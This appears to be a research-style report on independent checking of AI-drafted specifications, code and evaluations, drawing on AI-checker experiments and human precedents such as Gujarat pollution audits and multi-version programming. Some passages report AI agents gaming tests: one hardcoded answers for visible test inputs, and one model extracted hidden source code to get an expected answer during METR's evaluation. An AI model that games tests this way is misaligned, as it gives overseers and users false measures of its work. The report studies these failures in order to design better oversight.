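- People review everything the model drafts and remain responsible for it.
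- People make the decisions on priorities, feasibility and security.
- Teams keep the drafts under version control and link each requirement to its source and its tests.
- Teams use only AI tools approved for the sensitivity of their data.

The third of these is the most useful against specification errors. If every requirement has to point to an interview or a statement of needs, a reviewer can spot one that the model made up. This is less useful for catching omissions. DoD recommends tracking the percentage of requirements that have a source, but this can reach 100% even when the draft ignores half of what people said in the interviews. A team could find the omissions by checking whether each need that someone mentioned has a matching requirement. In the logistics project that the guidance describes, which has hundreds of interview transcripts, a team could do this by hand for a random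 sample of 20.

The department also suggests tracking how many AI-drafted requirements the reviewers change, and regards 20–40% as a sign of healthy collaboration, presumably because reviewers who change almost nothing may be trusting the model too much. But the figure doesn't distinguish important changes from trivial ones, and it doesn't count requirements missing from the draft. If a model drafts 100 requirements for a vehicle repair system and the reviewers tidy the wording of 30, the edit rate is 30%, which is within the target range even if nobody notices that the draft never mentions spare parts.

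Some of the other measures could also improve for the wrong reason. The guidance treats shorter reviews and growing confidence as good signs as long as quality doesn't fall. It measures quality partly by counting the defects people find in review or later. Reviewers who read less carefully will finish sooner and find fewer defects, and they may feel more confident too. Later testing should expose some of what they missed, but this is less likely if the same model wrote the tests from the same requirements.

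This is all advice and doesn't show what teams do in practice. The logistics project is an illustration, with no results. The guidance recommends trying the approach on one project and comparing the quality of requirements before and after. A useful trial would also include asking users of the finished system whether it does what they needed, because comparing documents can only show whether the documents improved.

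### Why the record is so thin

Other public cases each cover a single step. The Bellingham case covers only the drafting of requirements. The British government's Consult tool only summarizes people's views, so that case does not show whether the resulting policy met anyone's needs.

Errors that are easy to check are more likely to become public. If an AI-drafted government plan cites a study that doesn't exist, anyone with a search engine can find out in a few minutes. If the references are all real but the plan recommends a chatbot where people needed plumbers, a critic has to show what those people needed. By then the agency may have its own figures showing that the chatbot works.

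The public record can be very misleading about which failures are most common. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI-drafted plans, 50 contain invented references and 100 others have the wrong diagnosis. If journalists expose 40 of the plans with invented references and 2 of those with the wrong diagnosis, invented references would account for about 95% of the known failures, although wrong diagnoses were twice as common. An agency that learned from these cases would check its references more carefully but do nothing about wrong diagnoses.

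Successes are also hard to see. When a plan correctly identifies a need and leads to a good service, people have little reason to investigate who drafted it. If the agency didn't record its use of AI, the case will look like ordinary competent work. The known cases therefore can't show how often the loop causes harm, or whether it does so more often than human analysts working alone.

Agencies could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. They could record which model drafted each needs assessment and keep the first draft and any changes people made. Someone who had worked on neither the assessments nor the resulting services could then choose 30 projects at random, including ones that nobody had complained about, and ask the people affected, a year after each service opened, whether their original problem was gone.

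## Experiments that give the checking to a separate AI system

Nobody did the same work at Anthropic with and without a separate checker, so those cases can't show what one would have caught. Sion and April made that comparison for small programs. They registered their methods and two main hypotheses before the main runs, so they couldn't pick a favourable test afterwards. They treated the written specifications as correct, so the study covers only the narrowest form of the definition loop.

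They used three services: one for storing documents and taking payments, one for booking rooms and one for lending equipment. Each had a specification with ten requirements and a correct reference program. Sion and April wrote the first service, and models from Mistral and Alibaba wrote the other two. The services had 46 faulty copies in total, each with one small change that a few basic tests missed.

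Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, was the builder. It received the specification and the basic tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to fix any failures. Two checkers then wrote tests as well. One was Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh conversation, so it had context independence but not model independence. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had both. Each checker first wrote tests from the specification alone. The researchers froze those tests, then showed the checker the program and let it add more.

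The table shows the share of faulty copies that each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy of the same model | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

To test the difference, Sion and April counted the faults on which each set of tests did better. The fresh copy did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, with 34 ties. If the two were equally good, the chance of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would be

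2 × (12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.006

If each of 12 faults can favor either the fresh copy or the system it is compared with, there are 4,096 possible outcomes. The fresh copy leads 11–1 in 12 of them and 12–0 in one. Compared with GPT-5.5, the fresh copy did better on 13 faults, worse on none, and equally well on 33.

All the tests caught most of the faults, so only a few faults decided these results. On equipment loans, the builder and the fresh copy detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. But the fresh copy's advantage didn't depend on faults that the researchers had designed. On the two services that other models wrote, the fresh copy did better than the builder on seven faults and worse on none.

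The fresh copy also did more work than the builder. After writing its tests, it saw up to six altered versions of the program that those tests had missed, and it could add tests to catch them, which the builder had no chance to do. Checking each service took the fresh copy about 126,000 extra tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra effort rather than the fresh conversation.

A smaller comparison suggests that a fresh conversation does little by itself to help a model find errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Its F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh conversation and 27.1% in the original conversation that had produced the work, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%. Song first reported a clear advantage for the fresh conversation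 over a single review in the original one, but later dropped one run because its records might not be unedited model output. The advantage is statistically significant only if that run is included.

### Missing tests and open questions

In Sion and April's main study, every program the builder wrote was correct, so a checker had no shared misreading to expose. The builder had instead left some correct behaviour untested.

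For example, each payment request carries a key so that a user who sends it twice pays only once. The specification ties the key to the user, and the builder's program did this correctly. One faulty copy of the program tied it to the login session, so a user who logged in again and retried could pay twice. The builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one in the document lists, but the fresh copy of the AI system caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

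These tests would not have improved the builder's finished program, but they could stop a later edit from breaking it. That protection is useful, though it isn't evidence that a fresh copy would notice if the builder had misunderstood the specification.

The fresh copy also asked about points that the specification left open. Sion and April had deliberately left five such points in the documents service. In all five runs, the fresh copy asked whether an empty payment key was valid, and in three it asked how to treat upper and lower case outside the basic English alphabet. The builder and GPT-5.5 asked neither question, nor did another copy of Sonnet that read the code and the specification together. That may be because finished code already contains an answer to each open question, which makes the gaps harder to see. No checker asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents.

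These questions are the part of the study most relevant to specification errors, because only the client can answer them. They are also a good reason for the checker to read the specification before the code.

Reading the code first did not make Sonnet's tests worse at detecting faults. The copy that saw the code from the start detected 93.7% of the faults, compared with 90.6% for a copy that never saw it. This is compatible with Zhao, Zhou and Cohen's finding that models write tests that treat bugs in the code they read as correct behavior, because the code Sonnet read was correct.

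In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a written requirement and an existing program for each of 291 tasks, without saying whether the program met the requirement. The agents had to write checks that would reject a faulty version and accept every correct one. Each agent's success rate was 19 to 31 points lower when the program it was shown was faulty. A team seldom knows in advance whether its code is right, so writing some of the tests first is safer.

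### False alarms

A test that rejects correct behaviour is called a false oracle. In Sion and April's study, releasing only the programs that passed all of the fresh copy's tests would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs.

Sion and April had counted 323 of the checkers' tests as invalid, but the cause of 282 of these failures was a defect in the researchers' own software. Some tests were meant to run several times with different inputs, but the software ran them without any inputs, so they crashed on every program. A builder exposed the defect by rejecting the complaints and explaining why the tests were crashing.

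Sion and April then rescored the same tests with their inputs. The fresh copy now led the builder by 11 faults to none and GPT-5.5 by 10 to none. The release rule still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs when it used the fresh copy's tests, and none when it used GPT-5.5's.

Only 0.7% of the fresh copy's tests were wrong, but at that rate, a suite of 100 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰), assuming errors are independent. An automatic rule that stops a release after any failure would therefore stop many good programs.

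Most of the wrong tests required one answer to a question that the specification left open, such as whether a password may contain characters that the computer can't encode. Asking the client would have been more useful than failing the program. The builder could dispute a failed test, and no program became incorrect because of a wrong test. Someone has to settle the disputes, which adds to the work of using a separate checker.

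False alarms were a bigger problem in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, which included programs that met the requirement in a different way. No agent judged every version correctly on more than 63% of the tasks. The agents usually caught the faulty version, but their checks also tested for things that weren't in the requirement.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A second company's model may still be useful as a checker, despite GPT-5.5's poor result. The study compared only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of switching companies from the effect of differences in ability. GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens per service, so it may have done less work. The main theoretical advantage of another model is that it may misread a specification differently than the builder does, which can't help when the builder hasn't misread anything.

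Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, which had found that independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Coding agents running models from several companies wrote 48 acceptable programs from the original specification, in three programming languages. On a million test inputs, 27 of the programs never failed. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated.

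The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is far larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

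Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for the groups of three. However, much of the improvement is due to one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much voting helps on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that unrelated failures would have allowed when different models wrote the programs, and 24% when one model wrote all five. Using different models therefore helped, but their failures still overlapped a lot, especially on the unusual inputs that a client is least likely to try, such as the largest permitted values.

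Models also make the same mistakes outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In a second set of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

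Forecasting leaves more room for models to make different errors, but their errors are still strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

It isn't clear whether better models will be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies, and they cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) for a similar result. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The studies measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Multiple-choice questions that strong models still get wrong may also contain an unusually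 tempting wrong option. An organisation can't determine from either result how far two current models would overlap on its own specifications.

### When a different model helps

A different model is most useful when the first one makes mistakes that the second doesn't share. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. One model answered, and another accepted or rejected the answer. They measured the benefit as

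gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a different family of models. The gain was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. More accurate models were better at checking other families' answers but no better at checking their own, partly because they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

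This result differs from Sion and April's, but the two studies also used different tasks. Lu and colleagues had checkers judge answers that were often wrong, while Sion and April had them write tests for programs that were already correct. Lu and colleagues also used fairly small, older models, so the gains may not be the same size with current ones.

Mixing two kinds of checker may work better than using either alone. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the earlier study's 30 pieces of work, which contained 150 planted errors. One review by a fresh copy of Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7%. But the mixture beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by only about four percentage points, which could be chance, so GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer.

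The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. The software matched reviews to errors by comparing the reviews' wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the run used for this comparison were in English. The results also varied by type of work, with a fresh copy of Claude scoring slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code and GPT-5.4 scoring much higher on tutorials.

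Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker and cheaper Google model, had an F1 score of 24.0%, below the 27.1% Claude scored when reviewing its own work in the same conversation. Using another company's model as the checker also creates new false alarms. About 9% of the mistaken complaints from these models seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of those were claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

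A weak checker can also mislead by distorting other models' scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, its mistakes lowered the scores of more accurate models and raised the scores of weaker ones. More accurate models also lost points in the mathematics benchmarks that models wrote for themselves. An organisation could compare possible checkers by planting known errors in a sample of its own work and counting how many each checker finds that the builder had missed. A cheap model from another company may raise too many false alarms to be worth using.

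### Keeping the tests from the builder

A separate checker's tests are less useful if the builder can see them, because the builder can write code that passes those tests and does nothing more. In Zhao and colleagues' *SpecBench* experiment, one agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent wrote 2,900 lines that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. Giving agents more rounds to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, and sometimes widened it.

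*ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that hiding the tests completely cut cheating to almost nothing but lowered agents' performance on ordinary tasks, probably because they lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the performance, but agents could still write code tailored to the particular test cases.

Sion and April gave the builder partial feedback. When a test failed, the builder learned which guarantee the program had broken, the input that broke it and what the program did, but it never saw the test itself. *Building to the Test* (2026) reveals less, giving the agent only the names of the tests and whether each passed. Sion and April's builder had passed the hidden tests before receiving any feedback of this kind, so their study can't show how much hiding the tests helped. Hiding them probably matters more for long tasks, where *SpecBench* found larger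 gaps.

But if the checker has misread the specification, hiding its tests won't correct the mistake and will make it harder for the builder to dispute. That is a good reason to tell the builder what failed and why.

### One specification in two languages

The same model can also be made to approach a specification in two different ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries this with formal specifications.

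One of the tasks was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. A model wrote 30 specifications for this task, and only five were correct. Choosing the most common version would have failed, because that version, which appeared eight times, allowed −1 as an answer for every list.

Dai and colleagues instead cut ten draft specifications into fragments, from which they built two small formal languages for that one task. Both languages can express every draft, but they divide it into differently shaped pieces, so the model can't copy the structure of its answer from one language to the other. The model then wrote ten specifications in each language. A program called a solver compared the two sets, and the method accepted a specification only if the solver proved it equivalent to one in the other language.

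The researchers measured how often two wrong specifications were wrong in exactly the same way. On HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, the rate was 25.2% for pairs in one ordinary formal language and 21.9% for pairs across the two new languages. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%. The reduction was small on HumanEval+ and over two-fifths on LiveCodeBench, but agreement between the two languages still doesn't guarantee that a specification is right.

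Depending on the model and benchmark, 50–81% of the specifications this method accepted passed the researchers' correctness tests, compared with 28–70% for majority voting. Simply splitting the drafts into two groups and building a language from each gave worse results, so it wasn't enough for the languages to be different.

The two-language method accepted a specification for only 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. But the model's initial drafts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so voting must often have accepted a wrong one. Most of the two-language method's wrong acceptances came from tasks where none of the drafts was correct. The versions in both languages come from the same drafts, so they can contain the same mistake. The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

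Disagreement between the languages can also reveal an ambiguity in the task. Another task asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside a second piece of text, but it doesn't specify what to do if the word is empty. All ten specifications in one language counted an empty word as a match, while eight of the ten in the other treated it as a non-match. Each set on its own suggested a clear answer, and majority voting on the original drafts would have hidden the ambiguity. The solver can show that the two readings differ, but the person who asked for the program has to say which one they meant.

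## Evidence from separating roles between people and organisations

Governments and engineers separated roles between people long before anyone tried it with AI systems, often because they suspected a checker had a reason to be lenient. The best test of whether this works comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### Auditors who no longer depended on the factory

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative at 473 of these plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

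The existing system had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. Many auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

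The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

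Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked plants that were still under the old system. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, across eight pollutants.

| Who took the readings | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The changes therefore removed 81% of the false passes. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of those auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

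Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more violations at the plants researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest or skilled firms.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up their waste water. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 0.5% of readings.

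Because the four changes were tested together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on each other. For example, if audits were rechecked but auditors weren't assigned, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business.

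A team that uses AI to check its work can also choose a lenient checker, by trying five models or five prompts and keeping the report that finds the fewest problems. This requires neither bribery nor a motive on the model's part. Someone outside the team could remove this choice by assigning the checker at random, and people could recheck a random 20% of its verdicts. The accuracy bonus is harder to copy because a model earns no fee, but an organisation could keep the checkers whose past verdicts best matched the rechecks.

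The trial covers only the end of the definition loop, when someone judges the result. The law had already set the pollution limits, and engineers with instruments could measure the actual pollution. Random assignment and a fixed fee would not have helped the housing office's auditor, because it had only the wrong measure to work from.

### Doctors who sold the medicines they prescribed

Separating prescribing from selling medicines is a closer parallel to an AI supplier that assesses needs, because the conflict of interest affects the diagnosis or the choice of remedy. Before South Korea separated these roles, doctors and pharmacists both prescribed and dispensed drugs, which *Pharmaceutical reform and physician strikes in Korea* (Kwon, 2003) links to the overuse and misuse of drugs. The national insurer paid doctors a set price for each drug, so doctors who bought it for less kept the difference.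 In many clinics, drugs brought in more than 40% of revenue, according to *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics*.

In 2000 Korea banned doctors from dispensing drugs. *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing* reports that doctors then prescribed fewer antibiotics and other drugs, and were less likely to give antibiotics for viral illnesses, which antibiotics can't cure. The result for viral illnesses is more useful, because a fall in prescribing overall might mean that some patients went without drugs they needed. Fewer antibiotics for viruses suggests that profit had been distorting treatment, as the theory of credence goods predicts. The evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because Korea did not introduce the ban at random, and other things changed at the same time. Doctors went on strike, and the government settled the dispute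 by raising their fees by as much as 44%, which added to patients' costs.

Taiwan tried a milder form of separation. Chou, Yip and colleagues (2003), in *Impact of separating drug prescribing and dispensing on provider behaviour*, explain that separation had become popular in Asian policy debates as a way to slow the growth of drug spending and improve prescribing. But Taiwan's doctors lobbied to keep dispensing, and the government let clinics continue if they had a licensed pharmacist on site. Many clinics chose this option.

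Others opened "gateway" pharmacies, separate businesses that the doctors owned. After a payment reform in 2002, these pharmacies gained market share and clinics without one lost earnings, according to *Adverse pharmaceutical payment incentives and providers behaviour*. Many clinics sent nearly all their prescriptions to a single pharmacy. Doctors who owned pharmacies prescribed 7.6% more drugs than those who did not, and the policy failed to control drug costs overall.

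Taiwan's experience suggests that companies could get around a rule that the company assessing a need must not supply the remedy. An AI supplier could set up a separate consultancy, or pay an existing one a commission for each client it refers. The needs assessment would then carry a different company's name, but the assessor would still earn more by recommending a chatbot than by recommending a remedy that doesn't use AI. A buyer would have to ask who owns the assessor and who else pays it, as well as who wrote the assessment.

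### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Removing a conflict of interest does not prevent mistakes that honest people share. The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*. In multi-version programming, several people write the same program separately, then all the versions are run together and the majority answer is used. Its supporters hoped that the versions would rarely fail on the same input, so that the majority would nearly always be right.

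Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities a specification for part of an imaginary missile defence system. The students worked separately, with instructions not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. They were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Unrelated failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with its recent repeat.

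Eight of the 27 programs failed together on two inputs. One shared mistake was in code that used the angle at one of three points to decide whether they lay on a straight line. That angle is 180 degrees if the point is between the other two and 0 degrees if it is at one end, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The students came from different backgrounds, and in Knight and Leveson's first analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

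They blamed the students' misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic rather than the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier project used it. But when Ron and colleagues repeated the study with coding agents, some failures came from an ambiguity in the same specification, so a specification can seem clear after two rounds of use and still be ambiguous.

The result annoyed some supporters of the method, particularly Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students in the experiment had followed no proper development process, that the testing was inadequate and that the task was too small. They also pointed to their own project, in which six programs had 82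 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input. They had found no published test of independence in the critics' project. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Their strongest support came from a later NASA study of 20 programs, whose failures were again not independent, even though one of the critics took part and the development process was close to the one the critics recommended.

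The critics were right that the experiment was limited, since it covered one small program written by students. Knight and Leveson said so themselves, and they never claimed that multiple versions were useless. Their own figures show a large benefit. A group of three gives a wrong result when at least two of its programs fail. If each program fails with probability p and the failures are unrelated, the chance of this is about 3p². The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, so the formula gives

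3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015

or 1.5 failures per million inputs. The actual average for groups of three was about 40 per million, compared with 700 for a single program. Voting removed about 94% of the failures but left more than 25 times as many as the formula predicts.

| | Students' programs | Coding agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
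| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were unrelated | 127 | 115 |
| Failures per million inputs, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures per million inputs, groups of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better on average, but voting helped them less. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, so most probably contained at least two programs with the same mistake. Voting removed the unusual errors but not this common one. The comparison with the students is rough, because the agents used three programming languages and one very bad program raised their average number of failures. But it agrees with Nogueira and colleagues, who found that voting among five AI-written programs raised the share of correct solutions only from 88% to 91%. The choice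 of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

Both experiments treat the specification as correct, but Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that looked for mistakes in the specification. It produced two independent specifications in a formal language, compared them mathematically, and corrected the faults this revealed before anyone wrote a program. In another project, programmers worked from specifications in three different languages, but the same person had written all three, so the specifications were independent only in their notation.

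An organisation could do the same with a needs assessment, as long as the two analysts use different sources. If one reads the housing office's emails and the other visits tenants, a disagreement between their reports might be the first sign that the emails are incomplete.

### What independence means in written rules

Engineers and governments have turned this kind of experience into rules. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to check and how, and can report its findings without pressure from the developers. Financial independence means the developers don't control the checkers' budget.

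Auditors under Gujarat's old system had technical but not financial independence. The students were independent of one another in all three ways and still shared mistakes. A fresh copy of an AI model used as a checker has none of the three by default, since the team that runs the builder usually also chooses the checker, writes its instructions and pays for it. The hardest requirement for a model to meet is forming its own understanding of the problem, because it usually has only the document someone gave it.

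NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, guidance for the agency's software projects, calls for human oversight and independent verification of AI. The first item on its checklist is to decide whether AI is the right approach to the problem and to record the rationale. Few rules apply this early, while the problem is still being defined. The safeguard is weaker if the project team gets the rationale from the AI system it hopes to use.

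US procurement rules address companies that help write the requirements. When a company shapes the terms of a competition it might later enter, lawyers call the conflict of interest "biased ground rules". The company may write the specification around its own product without meaning to. Before the government began overhauling the Federal Acquisition Regulation in 2025, the regulation generally barred a company that had written the complete specification for a product from supplying it, at least until the first production contract ended. The overhaul has been replacing the regulation part by part, so buyers need to check the current wording before relying on it.

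The old rule also had an exception for companies that had developed a new system. They could go on to produce it, because they knew the most about it and their advantage was considered unavoidable. The government had therefore accepted the design theorists' argument against separation for development work, but not for ordinary products.

The rule was written for contractors and fits AI models badly. Suppose an agency hires an AI company to write requirements for a chatbot. The company is then a contractor that wrote a specification, so the rule would be relevant if it bid on the chatbot. Now suppose an agency employee instead asks the company's model to draft the requirements. The employee is the author, and the company may not even know about the purchase. It would be hard to argue that the company had prepared the specification, even though its model wrote most of the words.

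The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has a newer policy on buying AI systems, but it doesn't appear to close this gap. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the policy took effect on October 19, though contracting officers could use it earlier. Suppliers must make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factually, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. Will mentions no restriction on an agency using a supplier's model to draft requirements for a purchase on which that supplier may bid.

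The policy also excludes AI that contractors use internally, unless they deliver it to the government, the government has access to it, or the contracting officer decides otherwise. It would therefore usually not cover a consultant who had a model write an agency's requirements and delivered only the finished document. But the policy does allow the government to run automated tests on a model for bias and any other factor it chooses, so the government could test whether the model recommends its own developer's products more often than a neutral adviser would.

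There is a similar gap in the rules for choosing a winner. In late October, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported that no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies could use AI to evaluate bids. An agency could therefore use one model to draft the requirements and score the proposals, including a proposal to supply that same model. General duties of fairness still apply, and a losing bidder could protest, but would first have to find out what the agency had done.

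Contracts could fill some of these gaps, but few contain the right terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, 5.3% as concerned with transparency and 2.4% as concerned with fairness and accountability. States often adopt a contract another state has negotiated, which saves money but can spread one state's mistake to many others. If an AI model helped write the original, ten governments that seem to have reached the same conclusion independently may all have copied one AI-assisted draft.

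### Outside tests of AI models

AI developers already let outside organisations test some of their models. METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text first.

METR understood informally that the review would look only for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It could also freely publish anything that relied only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. By the standard of IEEE 1012, the evaluation was technically independent but not fully independent managerially. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misused its right, but published reports alone can't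 show how often developers block reports.

The evaluation also shows how much the result can depend on the definition of success, even when an outsider chooses that definition. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with this setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

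| How METR treated cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours |

METR published all three figures and considered none of them reliable. A developer that wanted to advertise its model or play down its risks could have picked whichever figure suited it. METR instead concluded, partly from the long-term trend and partly from other test scores, that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so this conclusion was less independent than METR's own measurements.

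A developer that sees an outside evaluator's test questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. But the evaluator can't take the model away and test it in private, because the developer wants to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Google DeepMind addressed both problems in August. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test inside a secure computing environment, where cryptographic checks confirm that Google can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights.

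OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested the model on unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry body that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on its own questions. The model was small and already more than a year old, so the pilot is better evidence that the method works than that the newest models are safe.

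As with hidden software tests, secrecy also stops the developer from disputing a question whose answer key is wrong. The evaluators could reduce this risk by releasing a random sample of questions after each round and replacing them. The pilot doesn't settle who decides what to test. Hidden questions from an outside body strongly protect against a developer fitting its model to the test, but they don't show that the test covers what users need.

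### What separation costs

AI has made one kind of separation, writing several versions of the same program, much cheaper. Three versions used to cost about three times as much as one, which largely confined the practice to safety-critical systems such as aircraft. Now a team can get a second or third version in minutes. But the best results in Gujarat came from engineers who visited factories with instruments, and AI doesn't make visiting tenants or inspecting boilers much cheaper. An organisation may therefore add plenty of models but do too few of the on-site checks that bring in new facts.

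Proper checks also cost more than sham ones. Gujarat's assigned auditors earned almost twice what plants normally paid, and the engineers' visits were an added expense. Korea's doctors received higher fees partly because the old system had let them earn a living from drugs. A buyer who bars AI suppliers from offering free needs assessments will likewise have to pay someone else for them, though this may cost less overall than a free assessment that leads to the wrong system.

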